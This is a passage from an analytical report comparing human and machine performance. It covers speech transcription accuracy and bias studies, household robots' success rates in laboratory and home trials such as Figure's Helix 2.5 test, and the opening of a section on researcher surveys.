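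Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training recordings, so a machine could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the four who do not appear there. The machine made more errors on those four than on the others (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), so the four were apparently harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a small effect from familiar voices, but such an effect can hardly explain the whole result.

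### What the telephone tests left out

Awni Hannun accepted that progress on Switchboard had been astounding but thought the claims of human-level performance were far too broad. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, he pointed out that Switchboard records each speaker on a separate channel, so the machine never has to separate two voices. On two of the CallHome calls in the Microsoft test, a second person was using the same phone as the main speaker. The machine, which assumed one speaker per side, got 37.5% and 64.7% of the second speakers' words wrong.

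Hannun also compared people with Deep Speech 2, a recognizer from the Chinese company Baidu. The machine fell further behind as background noise increased. People made more errors on non-American accents than on American ones, but he suspected most of the transcribers were American and expected people from the speaker's own region to do much better. Echoing rooms, compressed audio and the speaker's age also caused problems, and Switchboard hardly tests for these.

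His complaint about context also applies to the human baseline. The human error rate on Switchboard is roughly one word in twenty, and a friend who misheard that often would be difficult to talk to. Transcribers who hear isolated segments lack the context people have in ordinary conversation, where they can see the speaker's face and know both the speaker and the topic.

Hannun had the impression that human transcribers make fewer errors that change the meaning than machines do. Stolcke and Droppo found little sign of this in Microsoft's transcripts. People and machines mostly confused or dropped the same short words, such as "a", "the", "is" and "was". They also tended to have trouble with the same speakers, and the correlation between their error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

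The main exception was confusion between "uh" and "uh-huh". The machine often wrote a word like "uh-huh", which people use to encourage the other person to keep talking, when the speaker had said "uh" to avoid being interrupted. Human transcribers rarely made this mistake. It accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the machine's error rate, but it could mislead a program that has to decide when to speak.

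Stolcke and Droppo then showed visitors at a speech technology conference pairs of faulty transcripts, along with the correct text, and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), not significantly better than guessing. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 58%. Even so, if the machine had regularly produced nonsense where people made sensible mistakes, speech researchers should have noticed.

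### Unequal error rates

In 2020, commercial recognizers made almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple had the highest, 45% and 23%.

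The services got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. If transcripts with that many errors are useless, the averages understate how often the services failed completely.

Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part of the recognizers was responsible for the gap between Black and white speakers. The services' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words both groups used. Three public language models could also predict the Black speakers' sentences more easily on average, although the models did badly on some constructions, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". When Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap was just as large. This suggests that the cause is the acoustic model, which links sounds to words.

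But the Black and white speakers came from two separate interview projects, and comparing identical phrases does not control for differences in microphones or rooms. Comparisons among the Black speakers are more convincing because they all came from one project, and their errors increased with the number of features of African American English in their speech. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used many of these features. In Rochester, New York, where they used few, it was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

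*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from a single project in the Pacific Northwest, in which everyone read words in the sentence "write ___ today". Four services had an average error rate of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. IBM's service had the same error rate for both groups. The comparison is cleaner but small, with four speakers per group, and it used the services as they were in 2022.

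The gap did not disappear with newer methods. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic transcripts of Black and white patients talking to nurses at home. According to the summary in *Beyond Time Saved*, all four recognizers, even Whisper, which was trained on varied recordings, did significantly worse for Black patients. The largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is doing.

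None of these studies measures human accuracy, because they all used human transcripts as the reference. Professional transcribers may also do poorly. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones and colleagues played sentences in African American English to certified court reporters in Philadelphia, who made at least one mistake in about 40% of the sentences. A court that replaced its reporters with a machine might therefore lose less accuracy than Koenecke's figures suggest, although a transcriber who grew up with the dialect would be a fairer comparison.

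Results for Jamaican Patois suggest that a lack of data explains much of the problem. Whisper's large version got 89% of the words wrong, according to *TRIDENT* (2025). Madden and colleagues compiled about 43 hours of transcribed Patois and used it to train a smaller version further, which cut the error rate to 30%. They also fitted a formula to their results, where M is the size of the model and D the amount of training data:

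WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the data reduces errors by 17%, and doubling the size of the model reduces them by 16%. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 5% with data alone would take about 780 times as much data, or more than 30,000 hours. Extrapolating that far is risky, and developers can also use a larger model. But nobody is likely to transcribe 30,000 hours of Patois by hand, so better methods of learning from little data would help more for Patois than for standard English.

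### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Recognizers now make very few errors on clear speech read aloud. Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked*, a summary of public results from May 2026, lists error rates of 1 to 2% for the best recognizers on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. Crowd workers who transcribed the same collection for Baidu in 2015 got 5.8% of the words wrong. Machines are now clearly more accurate than crowd workers, but careful people may still be about as good as machines, since Lippmann's individual listeners had error rates of about 1 to 3% on business news read aloud.

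Even a recognizer with a low average error rate can miss many rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that one recognizer missed 1.5% of the common words in LibriSpeech but 32.9% of the very rare ones. On another collection of read speech, it missed 66.7% of the very rare words. For more than half of all the words it missed, at least one of two other recognizers got the word right from the same recording, so the sound was usually clear enough. Rare words include many names of people and drugs, and mistakes in these are likely to matter.

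Public leaderboards use harder material. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognizers on collections that include meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. As of March 2026, the lowest average error rate was 5.42% on short English clips and 7.32% on longer English recordings. For German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese it was 2.67%, which is lower because the test recordings in those languages are of people reading aloud, while much of the English is spontaneous.

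The best recognizer on short clips, from the company Cohere, did not contain a large language model, although several close behind it did. On a different test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro came second with an error rate of 2.9%. Google had not trained it specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Narrow programs can therefore still compete with general models, even though a general model can learn to transcribe very well without being trained specifically for it.

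By September 2026 the Chinese company StepFun led the Artificial Analysis ranking with an error rate of 1.7%, down from 4.7% for the previous version of its recognizer, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). This score can't be compared directly with Cohere's on the open leaderboard, because the two tests use different recordings. A rough comparison is possible through Whisper Large v3, which has an error rate of 7.44% on the open leaderboard's short English clips and 4.2% on the Artificial Analysis test. Cohere's recognizer makes 27% fewer errors than Whisper on the open leaderboard, and StepFun's makes 60% fewer on the Artificial Analysis test.

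Live transcription is harder because the system must produce text before the speaker finishes the sentence. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has an error rate of 2.6% on recordings and 4.0% in its live version, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026).

Developers have also added many languages. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average error rate of 5.2% on read sentences in 60 languages. Three months later, on 3 December 2026, Microsoft released a version that has a 4.5% error rate across 65 languages and transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds for ten cents, according to DoNews' *微软发布MAI Transcribe 2.5语音识别模型*. IBM's human transcribers took about 15 hours to transcribe the same amount. A Meta recognizer on the open leaderboard covers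 1,676 languages but ranks only 53rd in English.

None of these rankings includes human transcribers, but *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared a machine's transcripts with human ones for about nine hours of American broadcasts. A second person also transcribed 100 of the 600 clips. The machine differed from the human transcripts on 5.14% of words, and the two people differed from each other on 2.57%. If the people were equally accurate and all mistakes were independent, each person got about 1.3% of words wrong and the machine about 3.9%, three times as many. The recognizer may not have been among the best available, but broadcast speech is also much easier to transcribe than a family argument over the phone.

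People and machines were more evenly matched on damaged radio signals. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested both on New Jersey licence plate numbers heard over simulated emergency radio. Nobody can guess a licence plate from context, so this is mainly a test of hearing. People beat Google's recognizer under all conditions, but a program based on Whisper beat people when the bursts of errors were short and the radio used one particular compression method. The researchers had not yet trained that program on licence plates, which they expected to help. Where people still won, the reason may have been practice rather than better hearing.

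### Invented text and use at work

Recognizers such as Whisper also sometimes invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of short recordings. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do.

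The word error rate measures this problem poorly. Ten invented words in a thousand add only one percentage point, the same as writing "a" for "the" ten times, but they can put a crime or a symptom into the record. A silent recording has no word error rate, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. The religious radio study had to leave out one of its 600 clips for this reason. A recognizer that filled every silence with text could still do well on a test containing only speech.

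Not all extra words count as inventions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation programs and found that, in quiet English, extra words were often the largest source of errors. One ElevenLabs configuration added 8.1% extra words but got only 2.8% of words wrong, while another added 1.4% extra words. The scoring compared the transcripts with a script, so some of the extra words may have been hesitations or repetitions that the speakers really produced. In other languages, wrong words were the main problem, and even the best program had a total error rate of almost 11%.

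People already rely on automatic transcripts at work, with mixed results. Reporters at Tech Brew write in *Why IBM says speech recognition is not a fully solved problem* (2025) that they prefer using the program Otter for their interviews to typing, but that it keeps transcribing other words as "Covid". A journalist who was at the interview will easily catch this error, but someone who depends on captions because they cannot hear the speaker may not.

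Caption accuracy varies a great deal between services. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) ran the same fairly clear videos through seven services to find realistic but faulty captions, and chose Google Meet, which had the highest error rate, 31% on average. Viewers who saw captions with errors gave lower ratings to both the speaker and the content. This does the most harm to people whose accents the machine handles badly.

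### How machines compare with people

The direct comparisons give different results depending on the recordings and on how carefully the people worked:

| Recordings and human baseline | Machine errors | Human errors | Machine compared with people | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, crowd workers | 1–2% | 5.8% | Better | Codesota, 2026; Baidu, 2015 |
| Licence plates over damaged radio: Whisper-based program, short bursts, one compression method | – | – | Better | *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, 2025 |
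| Licence plates over damaged radio: Google's recognizer | – | – | Worse | Same study, 2025 |
| Calls between strangers, ordinary professionals | 5.8% | 5.9% | Level | Xiong and colleagues, 2016 |
| Calls between strangers, careful professionals | 5.5% | 5.1% | Slightly worse | Saon and colleagues, 2017 |
| Calls between friends and relatives, ordinary professionals | 11.0% | 11.3% | Level | Xiong and colleagues, 2016 |
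| Calls between friends and relatives, careful professionals | 10.3% | 6.8% | Worse | Saon and colleagues, 2017 |
| Religious radio | 5.14% | 2.57% | Worse | *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, 2026 |
| Business news with car noise | 12.8% | about 1% | Worse | Lippmann, 1997 |

The older rows are probably out of date. Recognizers have improved so much since 2017 that the best might now match IBM's careful transcribers on family calls, and they would certainly do better than the 1990s machines in a noisy car. To find out, someone would have to test current recognizers and careful transcribers on the same recordings.

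Near-perfect transcription would require fewer errors than any row of the table shows. For 99% of 20-word sentences to be free of errors, a recognizer could get only about one word in 2,000 wrong, assuming errors are independent. At StepFun's 1.7% error rate, about 71% of such sentences would be correct. Careful people do not reach one in 2,000 on telephone calls either, and with slurred speech there may be no agreed transcript to check against. So the realistic goal is to match a committee of careful transcribers who know the dialect and can listen to the whole conversation.

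A recognizer would have to do this with the speech and settings it handles worst, including rare names, Patois, and several people talking around one distant microphone. It would also have to write nothing when nobody speaks. The open leaderboard includes meetings but has no collection devoted to children or to people who switch languages mid-sentence, so a recognizer could rank first and still transcribe both groups poorly.

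## Robots doing housework in laboratories and homes

Household robots, like speech recognizers, do worst in conditions their developers did not prepare for, but the robots fail far more often. In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a two-armed robot fold towels it had never seen before. It folded all 50 but took about 25 minutes per towel. The team had programmed it by hand to lift a towel, turn it in front of its cameras and search for the corners, so it could not fold a shirt. When Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, it allowed them three minutes per towel. They folded a set of four towels and put them in a basket in 62% of attempts.

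### How a robot learns a chore

Most developers of household robots now train a vision-language-action model instead of writing such programs. This is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

The model learns chores from teleoperated demonstrations. An operator, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, does the chore with the robot's hands while a computer records the images, joint positions and operator's commands many times a second. The first version of Helix, Figure's vision-language-action model, learned from about 500 hours of such recordings, according to AINews.

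A robot cannot see every kind of cup in five hundred hours of training, so developers usually start with a network already trained on other data. Many use a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, which can already tell a laundry basket from a wastepaper bin. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

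Videos of people are another source of training data, though the network then has to relate human hands to robot ones. Physical Intelligence found that networks with little pretraining on robot data represented human and robot recordings very differently, but came to represent them similarly after pretraining on more robot data from more varied tasks. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes robots that learned from human video alone to find their way through cluttered spaces.

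The finished model produces movement in short runs. It takes the current images and joint positions, o, together with the instruction, ℓ, and predicts the next H commands:

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = f(o, ℓ)

In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, H is 50 commands, or about one second of movement. The robot carries out some or all of these commands, then takes new camera images. In the simplest form of training, the developer adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its commands and the operator's.

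Some developers divide this work among several networks. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one issues 200 commands a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network that keeps motion stable and natural, replacing 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Copying an operator has a well-known weakness. Demonstrations mostly show chores going well, so a robot that drifts slightly off course meets situations that its training did not cover, and it makes further mistakes there. Suppose that a chore takes 1,000 decisions and the robot goes wrong at each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it always recovers at once, it makes 0.1 bad decisions per chore on average. If it never recovers, a mistake at step 300 spoils the remaining 700 steps as well, and the average rises to about 50. With an error probability ε and T steps, the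 two averages are roughly:

with immediate recovery: εT
without recovery: εT²/2

Doubling the length of a chore therefore doubles the damage in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Predicting a full second of movement at once gives the robot fewer chances to drift, but it delays its reaction when something slips.

Developers reduce the problem by letting the robot practice. An operator watches it work and takes over when it starts to fail, which produces recordings of how to recover from the mistakes this robot makes. The robot can also learn from its own attempts. For π*0.6, a model from late 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The model learned to prefer movements that brought the robot closer to finishing than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of chores the robot finished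 per hour.

### Robot data compared with speech and text

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, about 1,400 times as many hours of data as the first Helix had. Language models learn from far more data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. Reading that many words aloud at 150 words a minute would take 3 billion hours.

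Robot developers have begun to catch up with speech recognition in the amount of training data they collect. In November 2025, Generalist introduced GEN-0, a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of real manipulation. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people have uploaded more than 16 million videos of themselves at work. Figure has paid them $15 million, less than a dollar per video. At Figure's later rate of 35 minutes of video per second, Index adds as many hours as Whisper's training data every two weeks. It would take about 160 years to match the 3 billion hours of text at that rate, although Figure says it is on a path to a hundred times as much.

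An hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, because it contains no robot commands. Nor does every kind of data help with the same problem. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 with one source missing and measured how often each did what the instruction asked and how often it succeeded:

| Training data | Success, familiar conditions | Followed the instruction, familiar conditions | Followed the instruction, unfamiliar conditions |
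|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| No recordings from other types of robot | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| No recordings from stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 66% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference under familiar conditions but helped the robot follow instructions about objects it had not trained on. Recordings made by stationary robots in many homes mattered most, even though π0.5's robot was mobile. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots like the ones in the tests. So a household robot can learn a good deal from cheaper machines if they work in enough different places.

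### Soft objects and touch

Laundry is a hard test for robots that learn by copying demonstrations, because cloth has no fixed shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no single correct place to grasp, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. Unlike a cup, which keeps its shape when it slips, the towel may take on a shape that no demonstration contained. Rivière and Denain estimate that Physical Intelligence's robots needed at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

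Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that more of the same kind of data will not solve such problems. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

His argument starts with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person lit a match in seven seconds, but took about four times as long after a researcher numbed their fingertips. The person still had normal eyesight, a lifetime of practice and an adult's intelligence. A robot that learns from video gets none of this touch information.

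Brooks also compares robotics with speech recognition. Neural networks learned to transcribe speech from recordings, but only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sound and which parts of it matter to a listener. Nobody has done the same for touch. If he is right, more robot data alone cannot make up for that missing work, because the recordings leave out the most important information, which is touch.

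Robot developers have responded mainly by building better hands. Figure's latest robot has touch sensors and palm cameras, and the company reports that the robot can pick out single pills and dispense exact volumes from a syringe. 1X, a rival company, makes a robot called NEO whose hands have touch sensing and force control, though Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Both companies evidently agree with Brooks that touch is useful, but they disagree with him about whether a robot can learn most of a chore from video and use its sensors for the rest.

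Robots can sometimes do precise work without a sense of touch. A Physical Intelligence robot has put keys in a lockbox and a door and turned them, which the designer of that challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". It had under nine hours of training data for most tasks in the same series. But the average success rate in the series was only about 52%, so it is still unclear whether a robot can do such work reliably without touch.

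A better test would repeat the match experiment on a robot. A developer could train the same robot twice on the same chores, once with its touch sensors connected and once with them disconnected. If it handled glasses, wet plates and buttons equally well both times, that would weaken Brooks's argument.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

A robot doing chores in a new home has to handle things it hasn't seen before. Physical Intelligence's examples are picking up an unfamiliar spoon from a pile of dirty dishes and knowing that clothes belong in the laundry hamper, not on the bed. The company trained π0.5 on data from about 100 homes, then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in other homes. It put away objects, wiped up spills and made beds, though it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain report that it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. The success rates for π0.5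 include partial credit, such as for each object put in the right place, so they are higher than the share of chores it finished.

Different companies test different chores in different homes, which makes their results hard to compare. BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities from Stanford University, gives everyone the same tasks. Its developers asked nearly 1,500 people what they would like a robot to do and built 1,000 activities from the answers. A 2025 contest used 50 of them and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, totaling more than 1,200 hours. The winning team adapted the π0.5 model and scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Worn or broken hardware cannot explain that score, because the robots were simulated. But simulators get cloth and friction partly wrong, so some strategies that fail in simulation might work in a real kitchen.

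Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is the largest of the trials in real homes. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he posted four hours of footage (Adcock, 2026). PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts and rules from Figure's report. Figure collected no training data in the homes. It used the sofas, beds and work surfaces already there, but set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand and checked that none had appeared in the demonstrations of the chores.

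A robot succeeded only if it finished the whole chore:

- In the living room, it had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- With the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- In the bedroom, it had to move two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and spread the duvet smoothly, with a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

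Figure counted an attempt as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) adds that the evaluations were blind and that a folded towel's four corners had to meet within an inch.

Figure ran the same test on a version of the software that had not learned from Index but was otherwise identical:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
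|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the first total, but the counts come to 8.3%. With 140 attempts per chore, chance could move the rates in the last column by about eight percentage points either way.

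The score for toys is low partly because there were many of them. If the robot handled each toy independently, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys with Index would correspond to a 94% chance per toy, compared with 81% without Index. The same calculation gives 89% per towel with Index and 54% without. So the robots were much better at single actions than at whole tasks, but their owners would care whether the whole living room was tidy.

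Index contains video of chores like these. Infobae reports that none of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, but at Figure's rate of upload, 1.9% of a single day's video is more than 900 hours. That is longer than all the teleoperated recordings used to train the first Helix. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but towel folding was not, and Figure also trained a separate final version for each chore. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would handle a chore that hardly anyone has filmed.

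The toys also made tidying easier to understand than it is in a family home. Everything on the floor belonged in the same basket, so the robot never had to decide what was rubbish or who owned it. It would have had to make such decisions if it had found, for example, a hearing aid wrapped in a tissue.

Other roboticists criticized the result within days, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes. Tony Zhao, who runs a competitor, Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots failed nearly half the time and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who develops humanoid robots at another company, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning does not generalize at all, because a system that generalizes should work in a new place every time.

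Ensslen's standard is too strict to be useful. The robots succeeded at least once in every home, and pretraining made them almost seven times as successful in unfamiliar places. Zhao's objection is stronger. Sunday's own robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), though each attempt involved one garment and Figure's involved four towels. A rate of 99.1% per garment would mean about 96% for a set of four, again assuming independent failures. That is still far above 62%, although the garments and places differed.

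One comparison suggests that unfamiliar homes may not be the main cause of the remaining failures. Figure had trained an older model, Helix 02, for one of the chores in the same place where it was tested. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much chore-specific data. π0.5 had likewise come close to a model trained in the test homes. If robots do no better in places where they were trained, the chore itself is still too hard for them. But Helix 02 was a different model, and a fairer test would run Helix 2.5 after training it in some of the 30 homes.

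Figure hopes that more data will remove the failures. It trained models on four portions of Index, each twice as large as the one before, and the error in predicting the next movement fell with every doubling. Using the smaller runs, it predicted the largest run's error to within 0.54% of the total change. This is good evidence that more data was still helping. But the relationship covers only an eightfold range and is about prediction error, not finished chores, so it can't be used to work out how much video would raise 56% to 99%.

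### Epoch AI's ratings of six chores

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, before these results, Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do six chores. A rating of "validated in lab" means robots had shown most of the necessary abilities fairly reliably in controlled settings. "Significant limits in lab" means they had shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "early research stage" means they had shown only fragments.

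| Chore | Rating | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in new homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
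| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, dropped a bag in an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water, with some on the leaves and floor | New plants and new places |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, made an omelet and a sandwich | Pasta, salad, and learning new recipes from a few examples |

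A chore can rank low even when robots do parts of it well, because the ratings are based on breadth. Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher only about 40% more slowly than a person, but it did not load forks or knives. Sunday's robot handled cutlery but took at least four times as long as a person. Combining both abilities in one robot may need only more engineering, but neither company had tested harder cases such as a nearly full dishwasher.

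Later results strengthen the two best ratings. In February, Figure had not shown that its tidying robot could cope with a new room. Helix 2.5 has since provided evidence of this for toys, beds and towels. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots opened doors, hung up clothes and made a bed, all in under two minutes. Speed is therefore less of a limitation than when most bedroom demonstrations were slow enough to need fast-forwarding. Sunday's results with 778 garments are further evidence that folding can be reliable.

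None of this moves either chore to Epoch's next level, "pilot deployment", which requires robots that work for real users and not just in a developer's trial. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes a model from Generalist that the company says reaches production-level success rates on a broad range of physical skills. This supports the view that robots can perform a practiced action reliably, but working on boxes and vacuum cleaners at a workbench doesn't test whether they can handle unfamiliar kitchens. Helix 2.5's trial did not include a kitchen either, and there is no comparable new evidence for the cooking, plants and trash ratings.

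### Robots that people can buy

The household robots that have sold widely clean floors or mow lawns. Rivière and Denain put the combined market at $10 billion and report that analysts expect it to double in five years. A robot vacuum avoids nearly all the difficulties described above because it has no hands. It can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still clean the carpet, but a robot hand that is ten centimetres off will miss a glass. iRobot still went bankrupt in December 2025, even though its vacuums navigated well.

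DYNA Robotics sells robotic laundry folding to businesses. In three months its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients through a laundry company, and 99% passed the quality check. The rest could still amount to 2,000 badly folded towels, but a laundry can put those back in the pile. The work suits a robot because the towels are alike and arrive at the same table, where somebody can help if it gets stuck. DYNA has also shown its robot folding shirts of different fabrics at about 40 an hour, and working in an office lobby and a parking lot, but its commercial success is with towels, the easiest kind of laundry.

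In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot meant for private homes. Buyers can pay $20,000 for early access or subscribe for $499 a month, and can reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit, according to Market Business News. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026).

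The first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores by itself. For anything else, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, they can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual-reality headset. The owner must then approve the operator's access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners keep rooms such as the bathroom private by marking them as off limits, but the robot then cannot clean those rooms.

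These sessions produce demonstrations from real homes, the kind of data that mattered most for π0.5. NEO's early customers are therefore helping to train the robot they are paying for, although 1X says sharing data is optional.

Accounts conflict on whether any customer has received NEO, 1X's household robot. 1X promised the first home deliveries for 2026. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the factory in Hayward, California, is in full production and that the company planned to reach private customers by the end of the year. *1X*, from the investor research site Contrary Research, says that initial consumer deployments have started, while Smartmania describes the first deliveries as still to come. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. NEO does not yet show that a robot can keep house by itself, because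 it is designed to work with a person's help.

### Intelligence, hardware, safety and cost

An early press test of NEO helps to separate these causes. A person controlled all of the robot's movements, yet it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The trouble therefore lay mostly in the robot's body or its link to the operator. 1X has since improved the hands, so a new test might go better.

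In Figure's comparison, by contrast, both versions of the software ran on the same kind of robot and did the same chores, yet pretraining cut the failures from 385 to 183. More than half of the original failures therefore cannot have been due to hardware alone. Figure could test whether hardware caused the other 183 by having experienced operators control the robots in the same homes and counting their failures.

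A robot's model can fail for reasons other than a lack of general intelligence. A robot that pinches a towel in the wrong place lacks a motor skill that people might have to practice too, however intelligent they are. Working out which unfamiliar object an instruction refers to is closer to what people mean by intelligence, and the robot in the π0.5 experiment was worse at this without web data. Noticing that a grasp has failed and trying another way is closer still. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 changed some roboticists' expectations because it does this with tasks it wasn't specially trained for. It works out the goal from the context, tries something and corrects its movements, whereas an ordinary vision-language-action model may repeat the movement that has just failed. If that approach proves more reliable, household robots could come to depend on general models, as many transcribers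 already do.

Safety concerns keep robots from some chores they might be able to do. 1X has initially blocked NEO from cooking. In a New York Times profile, Brooks argues that humanoids are not yet safe enough to be around people, partly because they can fall. If NEO's centre of mass is 85 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 250 joules, as much as a 25-kilogram sack dropped from one metre. A 60-kilogram robot of the same height releases twice as much. A lighter robot is safer but has less strength to lift a full laundry basket. Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs and hot appliances among the other things a household robot would have to cope with, and Figure's three chores tested none of these.

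Price matters even for a robot that works. Rivière and Denain report that a professional cleaner in the United States costs an average of $175 a visit, so a $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly cleaner would pay for itself in a little over two years. Figure's robot, which they list at $130,000, would take about 14 years. NEO's subscription costs slightly less than three visits a month, but a cleaner does work that NEO doesn't, such as cleaning the bathroom. And if a remote operator has to guide the robot for longer than the cleaner would have taken, the housework requires more paid human time than before.

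## Surveys of researchers on which milestones come first

Trials of transcribers and robots measure what machines can already do. To compare milestones that nobody has reached, one can ask researchers when they expect each one. The answers depend a good deal on who answers and how the question is worded.

### Speech researchers from 1997 to 2021

In 1997 the speech scientist Roger Moore gave attendees at a speech recognition workshop in Santa Barbara a list of twelve statements and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X if it never would. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that 45% of the 180 attendees responded. Their answers were so pessimistic that the meeting agreed not to publish them, for fear of the effect on funding agencies.

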